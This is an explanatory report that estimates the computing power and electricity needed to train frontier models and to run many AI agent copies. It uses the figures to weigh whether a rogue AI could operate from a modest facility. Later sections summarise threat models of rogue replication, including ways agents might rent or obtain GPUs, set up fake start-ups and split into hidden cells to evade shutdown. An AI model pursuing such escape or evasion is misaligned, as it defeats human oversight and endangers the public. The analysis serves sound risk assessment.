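# How much computing power and electricity a population of AI agents needs, compared with training a frontier model

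## What it takes to train a model and to run copies of it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. A developer sets these numbers in a long computation called a training run. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Anyone who has the weights can run copies of the model at once on as many suitable machines as they have. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

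Training a model and running copies of it both use accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). A common unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 10²⁶ FLOP and a chatbot's reply around 10¹⁴. Training such a model therefore takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies.

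Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A chatbot stops after answering a question, while an agent is a session of a model that keeps running. It plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results and acts again. Agents usually have longer inputs and outputs than chatbots, so they use more computation. A thousand copies of a model means a thousand agents working at the same time. Many agents can share one set of weights in memory, so a thousand copies do not need a thousand sets.

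Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts and uses 16 per token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, of which 104 billion are active, meaning the model uses them for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model occupies, since the next token may need any of the experts. The active parameters determine most of the arithmetic. Each requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so Kimi K3 needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, plus the computation that relates the token to earlier text.

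### Training as a single computation

Training improves the weights in steps. In each step, the accelerators run a large batch of text through the model, which predicts each next token, and compare the predictions with the real text. They use the errors to calculate a small correction to each weight. Different accelerators work on different text, and large runs also divide the model itself among them. The accelerators therefore have to exchange results and combine them into one new set of weights before the next step can begin.

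A training run is one computation, however many chips take part. The chips have to be available together for weeks or months, and a slow or broken one can hold up the rest. Nvidia's *DGX GB200 User Guide* (2025) describes the equipment that large clusters use. Very fast links join the 72 GPUs in a rack, a cabinet of servers, so that they work almost as one chip, and a second network joins the racks. Such links are called interconnect, whether they run inside a server or between distant sites. Nvidia also supplies software that saves the state of a run at intervals, isolates faulty parts and restarts from the last save after a crash, which could otherwise wipe out a week of work.

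After this first stage, developers refine the model, in part by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever led to success. This later stage involves a lot of inference, because the model has to generate the attempts.

The computation needed for a training run depends on the number of active parameters and the amount of text. The usual estimate is six FLOP per active parameter per token, roughly two for making the predictions and four for calculating the corrections. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens. By this estimate, that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of Ostrovsky's frontier figure.

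A run of that class needs far less than a giant campus. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 33 billion active parameters from a South Korean government programme, whose main training run was planned around 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for about 70 days. Frontier developers use hundreds of thousands of GPUs, as Ostrovsky notes. Their experiments, dead ends and unreleased models take many times the computation of the final run.

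### Inference as many small jobs

To run a model, an operator first has to load its weights into accelerator memory, which takes several accelerators for a large model. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models. Its developers' guide, *Kimi K2.6*, lists a single server with eight H200 GPUs, or four of the newer B300s, as enough for a model of a trillion parameters. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer, describes how to run the previous version on one machine, where the weights fill about 550 of the 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory.

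Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large. It barely fits on a server with eight B300s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the instructions for a rival program, specifies 32 GPUs if they are H100s. To serve many users cheaply, an operator will want more than the minimum. Moonshot AI recommends groups of 64 or more closely linked accelerators in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026).

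Even so, running a model takes far fewer GPUs than training one. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives typical figures of tens of thousands of GPUs to train a frontier model and a few dozen to run each instance of it. Instances do not need to exchange calculations with each other, so they can run in different racks or different countries, and a fault in one stops only the agents that depend on it. Agents on different machines can still cooperate by sending text and files, which ordinary networks carry easily. An operator can start with one server and later add others, including different makes in other buildings.

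Inference has two stages. During prefill, the accelerators process the whole input (the instructions, the documents, and the record of what the agent has done so far) at once. They store intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache so they don't have to process the same text again. During decode, they produce the output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. An agent's context length is the number of tokens its model takes into account when producing the next one.

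The two stages strain different parts of the hardware, which makes it more efficient to serve many agents together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates the timing for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. With each weight stored in four bits, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. At every decode step, the chips move these weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which takes a little under a millisecond at the rack's full rated speed. The arithmetic for a single agent's next token takes far less time, so a rack serving only one agent would leave most of its arithmetic capacity idle.

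Operators therefore put many agents into one batch, which a group of accelerators serves at the same time. At each step, the accelerators read the model's weights from memory once and generate a token for every agent in the batch. With a mixture-of-experts model, a large batch uses most of the experts at each step, whereas a lone agent would need only some of them. For agents that each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, Epoch AI's formula gives a decode time of 868 milliseconds plus half a millisecond per agent. A batch of 100 agents would then take about 920 milliseconds and a batch of 500 about 1,120, so the larger batch would produce five times the text in roughly a fifth more time on the same hardware.

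The gain has a limit, which comes sooner when agents have more text in context. Agents share the weights, but each has its own KV cache, which the chips must also read at every step. In this example the cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and grows in proportion to the context, so an agent holding 128,000 tokens would need about 4.5 gigabytes. The arithmetic per token also grows. Epoch AI estimates that larger batches stop raising the rack's output at around 870 agents when each has an input of 8,000 tokens, and at 130 when each has 25,000. Actual servers are slower than these formulas suggest. When Epoch AI fitted its model to benchmark results, it found that servers achieved about 30% of their rated memory speed and 65% of their rated arithmetic speed.

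Developers can make models more efficient to run in several ways. Most layers of Kimi K3 keep a fixed-size record instead of a growing cache. Operators can also keep an agent's cache between turns, so prefill covers only the new material. Moonshot AI reports that on coding work, over 90% of the input to its own service is already stored. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. vLLM used this method to raise Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 GPUs.

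### From one chip to a whole facility

Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in watt-hours. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at up to 700 watts, so one running at full load for an hour uses 700 watt-hours. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query and about 50 watt-hours for a request to an agent that reasons at length.

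The same article cites an estimate of 0.31 terawatt-hours (310,000 megawatt-hours) for training xAI's Grok 4 model. A steady supply of 35 megawatts would deliver that much energy in a year, and 140 megawatts would do so in three months. The total energy mainly affects the electricity bill, while the power determines how much the grid connection, generators and cooling must handle at any moment, and therefore how large the site must be.

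A data centre's facility power includes the draw of its accelerators, the rest of each server, the network and cooling, as well as electrical losses. In December 2025 Epoch AI broke this total down for sites using Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak operation. The other parts of the server multiply the GPUs' rated draw by 1.53. Network switches and management machines outside the servers multiply the result by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. Facility power is therefore 2.44 times the GPUs' rated draw, and the GPUs account for about 40% of it. At that ratio, an H100 rated at 700 watts needs about 1.7 kilowatts of facility power.

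Only the last two factors, which together come to 1.6, apply to a complete server or rack, because its stated draw already includes its internal parts. Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, so the server needs about 16 kilowatts of facility power. Starting from the eight chips gives just under 14 kilowatts. The difference is a fair indication of the uncertainty. Epoch AI took its factors largely from reference designs and product specifications, and some kinds of cooling equipment are up to twice as efficient as others. The institute uses a factor of about 1.3 for the final step in its database of data centres, and it rounds the total factor to 2.5 in its estimate of the power needs of all AI chips.

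Newer accelerators each draw more power but do far more computation, so a megawatt supports fewer chips than it once did but more total computation. Nvidia's Rubin GPU will be rated at 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. That would mean about 5.6 kilowatts of facility power per chip. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year.

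### Five sizes of facility

| Size | H100s | Racks of 72 GB200 GPUs | Comparable electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server (about 10 kW) | 8 | less than one | An electric shower while it is running |
| 1 MW | about 590 | about 5 | 800 US homes |
| 10 MW | about 5,900 | about 50 | A town of 8,000 homes |
| 100 MW | about 59,000 | about 520 | A city of 80,000 homes |
| 1 GW | about 590,000 | about 5,200 | The city of Seattle |

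The first row gives the power drawn by the server alone, and the others give power for the whole facility. The rack column uses Nvidia's figure of 120 kilowatts for one rack, or about 190 with the surrounding equipment. The household comparisons use Ostrovsky's figure of 29,000 watt-hours a day for an average American home, an average of 1.2 kilowatts.

A server with eight GPUs is about 90 centimetres deep and weighs 130 kilograms. One megawatt powers a room with a handful of dense racks and their cooling. At 100 megawatts, the computers fill buildings the size of several football fields, according to Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* xAI brought a 140-megawatt site into operation in only 122 days. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant, and Quartz (2026) reported that five AI sites of at least that size were due to come online during 2026. The record for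 power capacity at a single data centre has been doubling every ten months.

### Why the size matters

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acts outside the control of its developers or any lawful operator. Whether it would need a gigawatt campus or could manage with a few megawatts depends partly on whether it had to train its own frontier models, which would require a facility near the bottom of the table. If it only had to run copies of an existing model, it could start with one server, and its needs would then depend on how many agents it ran and how much computation each used.

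Few countries can support the largest build-outs. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. By the same figures, a one-gigawatt campus would use about 3% of British generation, and a ten-megawatt facility 0.03%. The largest sites are hard to hide because their cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

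If a rogue AI needs a campus of that kind, only a few countries could host it, and their governments know where the sites are. If a few megawatts is enough, many countries that will never train a frontier model could host it too, and an agreement among the leading AI powers would not include most of them.

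## The case that a modest facility is enough for a rogue AI

People who think a rogue AI could manage with a modest facility point out that training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Once training ends, the computer that trained a frontier model can run a very large number of copies, so a small fraction of that computer could run thousands. Anyone who held the weights could do the same on a separate machine the size of that fraction.

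Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made an influential version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed only an AI that could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, whereas many earlier writers had worried about AI far more intelligent than any human. He estimated that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each".

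The inputs came from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same foundation, which estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That many workers would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky's assumptions were for AI of this kind arriving early, around 2036. Cotra's central estimates would have given more copies.

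Karnofsky also argued that a "relatively modest amount of property" could house a huge population of AI systems. The size of the facility would depend on the chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so at best it could run ten of Karnofsky's copies. A ten-megawatt facility with 5,900 H100s could run up to 59,000. Three hundred million copies would need at least 30 million H100s and more than 50 gigawatts, well above the 20 to 30 gigawatts that all AI data centres in the United States may need by late 2027. If chips' energy efficiency improved by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022 until 2036, the same population would still need about half a gigawatt.

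A modest facility could therefore run as many AI workers as a large organisation employs, but not a population that rivals humanity's. Karnofsky expected the first copies to earn money and multiply, so a small site would only be the start. The argument for a modest facility needs only the weaker claim that tens of thousands of skilled agents would be dangerous in themselves or could grow into something dangerous.

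### Copies of GPT-4 on the chips that trained it

Tom Davidson, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023) that the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at once, each producing ten words a second. The figure would rise to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

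OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the length of its training run, so Davidson worked from estimates. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days implies a computer that performs 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Davidson used a rule of thumb for balancing a model's size against its training data to estimate that the model had about 500 billion parameters, which implies 10¹² FLOP per token. The computer could therefore write 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Davidson treated words and tokens as the same thing. If each copy wrote ten words a second, or about 13 tokens, the computer could run closer to 225,000 copies.

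Later estimates changed the inputs but did not overturn the result. They put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, with perhaps a tenth of them active, and its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the run took 100 days, the same chips could run roughly 500,000 copies at ten words a second each. That is fast for one worker, since people read about four words a second and type fewer than one.

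The same month, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* gave an illustrative calculation for an AI able to do all the research work at an AI company. The chips used to train it could perform 40 million forward passes (runs through the model) a second, each normally producing one token. Davidson compared this with the hundreds of people who were then improving the best models at such companies.

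Davidson also raised the main difficulty with such comparisons: the useful work done per token varies. An early system might need a thousand forward passes to match what an expert does in one second, so 40 million passes a second would be worth 40,000 experts. Davidson argued that this would still be a dramatic increase in research labour, and that later systems would match an expert's second of thought in a few passes. The claim about later systems is a prediction, and a rogue AI running an early model could not count on it.

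### The ratio behind the estimates

A simple ratio connects training with the number of copies. Training a model with N active parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. Writing one token with the finished model takes about 2 × N. With the computation of one training run, the model can therefore write 3 × D tokens, three times as much text as it learned from. If training lasted T seconds, the same chips can afterwards write 3D/T tokens every second. Dividing by r, the number of tokens each copy writes per second, gives the number of copies that can work at the same time:

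copies = 3D / (T × r)

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The training cluster can then generate about 10.4 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model generates 35 tokens a second, or about 26 words, the cluster can run about 300,000 copies. At the speed of a human reader, a little over five tokens a second, it could run two million copies, which would produce the same total amount of text.

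A larger model takes more compute to run, but training it in the same time also takes a proportionally larger cluster, so the parameter count N cancels out of the formula. Davidson assumed that each new GPT model would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Only the extra data increases the number of copies, so Davidson's figure grew tenfold with each generation.

In practice, developers enlarge the model and the data together. In *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks*, Liu works through a standard rule for dividing computation between the two. By this rule, a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on 17 trillion tokens, which takes 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula gives about 170,000 copies of this model after a 100-day run, at 35 tokens a second. Under the rule, data grows with the square root of computation, so a run with 100 times the computation would yield ten times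 as many copies. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* makes the general point that the more computation an AI takes to train, the more copies of it that computation can run in parallel.

Some claims about larger populations fit the formula only if the copies run at particular speeds. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* predicts that a million AGIs will likely be available as soon as the first one finishes training. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The essay gives the training data of Meta's Llama 3 as 15 trillion tokens. The hardware for a 100-day training run on that much text could run a million copies at about five tokens a second, which is roughly human reading speed.

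In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more demanding claim. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. If human speed means reading speed, a million instances at ten times that pace would need a cluster able to train the model on about 150 trillion tokens in 100 days. Amodei links his figure of millions of instances to the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, which are larger than those behind the earlier estimates.

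### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the tokens a copy writes, but the model also has to process everything the copy reads, which takes a similar amount of computation per token. An agent that reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes needs nine times the computation given by the formula. The 300,000 copies in the example would fall to about 33,000, or to about 165,000 if the operator had already stored 90% of the input in the KV cache. Long contexts reduce the number of copies further, because relating each new token to the earlier text takes computation that 2 × N does not include.

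The formula also assumes that the chips are as busy generating text as they are in training, when in fact more of their arithmetic capacity sits idle. If a cluster achieved 40% of its rated arithmetic speed in training and 15% when generating text, the count would fall from 300,000 to about 110,000. Large batches narrow this difference, but a small operator with few agents benefits less from them than a large one.

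Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks, raises the number of copies the training cluster could run, because it adds to the computation of training without increasing the computation the finished model needs per token. If this stage took as much computation as the first, a developer would need a cluster twice as fast to finish both in 100 days, and that cluster could run 600,000 copies. But reinforcement learning also leads models to reason at length before they answer, so each copy may need more tokens to complete a task.

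Epoch AI lists several other ways developers can shift compute between training and running a model. They can train a small model for longer than the standard rule recommends, or train it on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Both methods reduce the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, so they raise the number of copies that can run for a given amount of training compute. Letting a model reason step by step, or having it make several attempts and choosing the best, reduces the training compute needed but increases the compute used for each result. An estimate based on a model's training run can therefore be too low or too high, depending on which methods its developer used.

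### How uncertain the count becomes for future models

For models that do not exist yet, the largest uncertainty is how much computation each token needs. The table is based on a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 2,000 times the size of a recent frontier run, spread over 100 days. Each copy works at human reading speed, except in the third row. The computer is the same in every row.

| Assumed cost of running the model | Copies |
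|---|---|
| Cost per token grows as fast as training computation, starting from GPT-3 | 20,000 |
| Model size follows the rule in Liu | 49 million |
| Each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, an estimate for the human brain | 23 million |
| Cost per token stays at Kimi K3's level | 21 billion |

The first and last rows are hard to defend. The first would require developers to put all the extra computation into larger models and none into more data, but they already train on far more than the 300 billion or so tokens OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The last would require training a model of Kimi K3's size on hundreds of thousands of trillions of tokens, or doing an equivalent amount of reinforcement learning. The two middle rows are more plausible and fairly close to each other, although they start from different premises.

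These numbers count copies, and a copy may do more or less work than a person. If a model needs a thousand tokens where a person would need one, 49 million copies do the work of 49,000 people. But a copy can work around the clock, three times as long as a person with an eight-hour workday. Quality also varies by task. A model may write software better than most professionals and still waste days on a mistake that a person would notice at once. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* acknowledges that its picture of many mediocre AIs may be wrong if using more computation at inference greatly improves results. An operator might then get more from a few agents that think for a long time than from many that answer quickly.

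### From a training cluster to a small facility

The estimates so far describe what a developer could do with its own cluster. A rogue AI might have a copy of the weights but far less hardware. The same formula gives the share of the training cluster needed to run a smaller number of copies. In the example where the full cluster runs 300,000 copies, 1,000 copies would take about 0.3% of it and 10,000 about 3.4%.

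If the training cluster drew 140 megawatts, 1,000 copies would need about 0.5 megawatts and 10,000 would need about 5. If it drew a gigawatt, 1,000 copies would need about 3.4 megawatts and 10,000 about 34. The copies use the same share of the training cluster's power in both cases because, with equal data and training time, the gigawatt cluster trains a larger model, which takes more power to run.

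A rogue AI could also use a smaller model. A copy of Kimi K3 writing 35 tokens a second performs about 7 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Seven H100s running at their full rated speed could do the arithmetic for a thousand copies, but they could not hold the model's weights. The published instructions specify 32 H100s, which need about 55 kilowatts of facility power, and measured servers run far fewer agents per chip than the arithmetic alone would allow. Memory is the tighter limit at this size, so a calculation from FLOP alone underestimates the facility needed.

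The strongest economic reason to expect a small operator to do well is that someone else has already paid for training. Epoch AI models an AI system's output as proportional to the computation used to run it times the training computation raised to a power of about one, so halving the hardware that runs a given model halves the output. A small operator that obtains a frontier model's weights therefore gets the same output per unit of computing as a large operator running the same model, as long as it has enough chips to hold the model and process requests in reasonably sized batches.

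In the same model, a developer that doubles its hardware can run twice as many copies and also train a better AI, so its output could rise fourfold. Epoch AI cautions that the trade-off between training and inference usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and that the exponent relating output to hardware is uncertain. Even so, a rogue AI with a fixed model and a fixed facility would fall behind a developer that improved both, which is the basis of the opposing view.

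### METR's threat model for rogue replication

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems can act on their own, considered whether AI agents outside human control could grow to thousands or millions of human-equivalents, each an amount of AI work equal to one person's. It found no decisive barrier to this.

METR used 10,000 H100-equivalents as one of its marks of scale. Running that many actual H100s would take about 17 megawatts of facility power, more than a small computer room but less than 2% of a gigawatt campus. The number of agents such a facility could run depends on the model. With the resources per copy that Karnofsky assumed, it could run up to 100,000 copies. If the model in the earlier example had been trained on a 140-megawatt cluster, the facility could run about 36,000 copies at 35 tokens a second each.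 For Kimi K3, the theoretical maximum would be about 1.4 million copies, but real servers would not come close to that number at the same speed.

Thousands of human-equivalents are therefore plausible at this size, even after a large discount for reading and idle chips. If each copy needed ten times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the 36,000 copies would do the work of about 3,600 people, or roughly 11,000 if they worked day and night. Millions would require an unusually efficient model, slower copies or much more hardware.

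METR's researchers disagreed about the threat. Their conclusion leaves room for this, since a population of agents might be able to overcome each obstacle separately but not all of them together. The finding supports the view that the need for computing power would not by itself rule out a large rogue population. It does not establish how likely such a population is to arise, or how much it could achieve against opponents with far more computing power.

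### Inputs that have changed since

Karnofsky's 2022 calculation assumed a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, which now looks very high for useful agents. Developers have trained models that plan, use tools and carry out long tasks with about 10²⁶ FLOP, a ten-thousandth as much. The much smaller training cluster could run fewer copies, though each copy also needs less computation than Karnofsky assumed. If each copy used as much computation per token as Kimi K3 and ran at 35 tokens a second, it would need about a fourteenth of his figure, and 10²⁶ FLOP would run about 450,000 copies for a year. That is far fewer than the several hundred million in his calculation.

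The computation needed per token has fallen in a similar way. Davidson's 2023 estimate used 10¹² FLOP per token, and Kimi K3 needs about a fifth of that. Newer chips also perform more computation for the same electricity. Both changes let a megawatt run more copies than the original estimates implied.

The way people use models has moved in the opposite direction. An agent now reads files, web pages and the results of its own commands, and often reasons at length before it acts, whereas in 2023 it was natural to picture a copy as producing a steady stream of words. By Our World in Data's figures, a long agent request uses about 170 times as much energy as a typical chatbot query. The agent's tasks are harder, so this ratio does not measure a loss of efficiency, but it makes Davidson's allowance of a thousand forward passes for each second of expert work look more realistic than it may have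 seemed at the time.

Access to weights has also changed. Karnofsky and Davidson estimated what a developer could run on the computer it had just used for training. An operator can now run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without training a model first.

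## The case that a rogue AI would need computing power on the scale of the largest labs

Critics of the view that a modest facility would be enough for a rogue AI mostly accept that a few megawatts can run thousands of agents, but they doubt that thousands of agents could achieve much while companies and governments run millions. Some also argue that the first AIs able to match human experts will each need far more computation than earlier estimates assumed, or that a population of agents unable to train new models would soon be out of date. These arguments are independent, but each implies that a rogue AI would need computing power close to that of a leading developer.

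### A small population among millions of other AIs

The argument about relative scale developed in a forum debate that began in May 2024. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) warned that researchers were neglecting the danger of AI systems that copy themselves to new machines and adapt to attempts to stop them. If renting a GPU costs a dollar an hour and an AI can earn more than that, it can use the surplus to rent another GPU and start another copy. Segerie expected the population to level off eventually, but thought it could become as hard to eradicate as an endemic virus.

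Critics who answered the post argued that rogue agents would have to hide from the people trying to shut them down, and that a larger population would be easier to detect. If the agents spent large sums, they would also have to deceive banks and the police. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading labs with a fraction of the hardware, while companies ran millions of other AIs, many of them doing AI research. The critics limited their argument to AI at or slightly above human level, because they thought superintelligent AI could manage all this.

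Competition would also limit how fast a rogue population could grow. A company can legally run the same kind of self-supporting AI service, with bulk discounts on hardware and no need to hide. As more companies do so, the price of AI work falls towards the cost of the computing, which leaves little profit for a rogue AI that pays for its own GPUs. It could steal computing power instead, but a server that can run a frontier model earns its owner a lot of money, so the owner has good reason to watch for unauthorized use.

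Defenders of Segerie's position replied that GPUs are easy to obtain. One participant had just rented three servers with eight H100s each without an identity check. They argued that an AI could also recruit people to buy GPUs in shops or set up fake start-ups to order them, and could divide its agents into dozens or hundreds of separate cells so that discovering one would not expose the rest. But the participant who made this case most fully declined to claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's GPUs, or as many as a well-funded company, and expected the AIs' position to worsen over time as producers became more careful about who received newer chips.

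The five per cent share that even a defender of the replication risk thought out of reach would fill a data-centre campus of the largest kind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. Five per cent of the operating chips is 800,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 1.4 gigawatts of facility power if they were actual H100s.

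### The size of the leading developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers each used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The table compares these estimates with a rogue fleet of 10,000 H100-equivalents, one of METR's reference points for scale, and with a fleet ten times as large.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Multiple of a 10,000 fleet | Multiple of a 100,000 fleet |
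|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 174 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 158 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 119 | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 100 | 10 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 62 | 6 |
| Sum of the five | 6,127,000 | | 613 | 61 |

The evidence is stronger for some developers than for others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its OpenAI figure on the company's own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives nearly the same result. The Anthropic figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity. The DeepMind figure depends on a guess that the lab gets between a third and two thirds of Google's AI chips. These uncertainties could change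 the order of the developers, but not the comparison with a small rogue fleet, because even the lowest figure in any of the ranges is 55 times as large as 10,000.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents may overstate a rogue AI's capacity to run agents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chips to this unit by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, but agents also depend on memory speed and on how well the chips work together. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew by that factor while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. A rogue AI with older chips could therefore run fewer agents, relative to the largest labs, than the table suggests.

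The developers are also adding computing power quickly. OpenAI's computing capacity rose about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. Worldwide capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

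In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their computing capacity over that calendar year. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents, 700 times as many as a rogue fleet that had stayed at 10,000. If a rogue AI had to keep pace with the labs, its fleet would also have to quadruple every year, reaching 640,000 H100-equivalents after three years, and would soon outgrow a modest facility. If the fleet began with H100s drawing 17 megawatts and its chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, it would need about 400 megawatts by then.

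### A forecast for the end of 2027

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected how many AI researchers a leading company could run by the end of 2027. The forecast was written in April 2025 to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research within a few years. In the last quarter of 2027, the company would have 15 million H100-equivalents and would use 6% of them to run about a million copies of an AI researcher, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. Dean's more detailed table gives a lower average for that quarter, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is equivalent to about 19 million copies at human speed.

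The hardware part of this forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, which lies between Epoch AI's estimates of chips in operation and chips sold. Dean also expected the leading company to average one million during 2025 and four million during 2026. OpenAI's total rose from roughly 390,000 to 1.74 million during 2025. If it quadruples again in 2026, its average for the year will be just under four million.

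The number of copies also depends on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from chip counts. Dean assumed that the best model would shrink from the equivalent of 10 trillion active parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable, and that most copies would run on chips designed for inference. Dean called the 6% share a best guess.

The forecast also partly supports the modest-facility view. It assumes that each H100-equivalent will need about 550 watts by 2027, so a ten-megawatt site could power around 18,000 of them. With the same model and equally suitable chips, the site could run between 11,000 and 18,000 copies at those very high speeds. The company's AI researchers would outnumber these copies about 55 to one, but the copies would still do as much thinking as several hundred thousand people.

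### Fewer and more expensive agents

In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the first expert-level AIs would be as numerous as estimates like Karnofsky's imply. Greenblatt argued that if the first AI to match top experts does so mainly by thinking at great length, each copy will use a lot of computation, so a given computer will run far fewer copies.

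Greenblatt illustrated this with a rough calculation. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on computing at the time, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour in three years. If a human expert costs $300 an hour and an AI of equal ability costs ten times as much, the company could then run 5,000 such AIs. Since each would work about four times as many hours as a person, they would do the work of 20,000 experts.

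OpenAI's spending has roughly followed this path. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion for 2026, or $5.7 million an hour. Another tripling would bring it to $17 million an hour. The tenfold cost is an assumption, chosen to show how much the count depends on it.

Under the same assumptions, a small operator could get very little work done. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably paid about $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent in 2024. At that price, 10,000 of them cost $20,000 an hour, which pays for six or seven of Greenblatt's AIs, or the work of about 27 people. A fleet of 100,000 would do the work of about 270 people. In the earlier example, where each copy used ten times as many tokens as a person, 10,000 H100-equivalents did the work of about 11,000 people. The two results differ by a factor of 400, almost entirely because the calculations use different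 amounts of computation for the same work.

At Greenblatt's cost, a rogue AI would need about 3.75 million H100-equivalents to do the work of 10,000 top experts. That is more than twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and would take several gigawatts of power.

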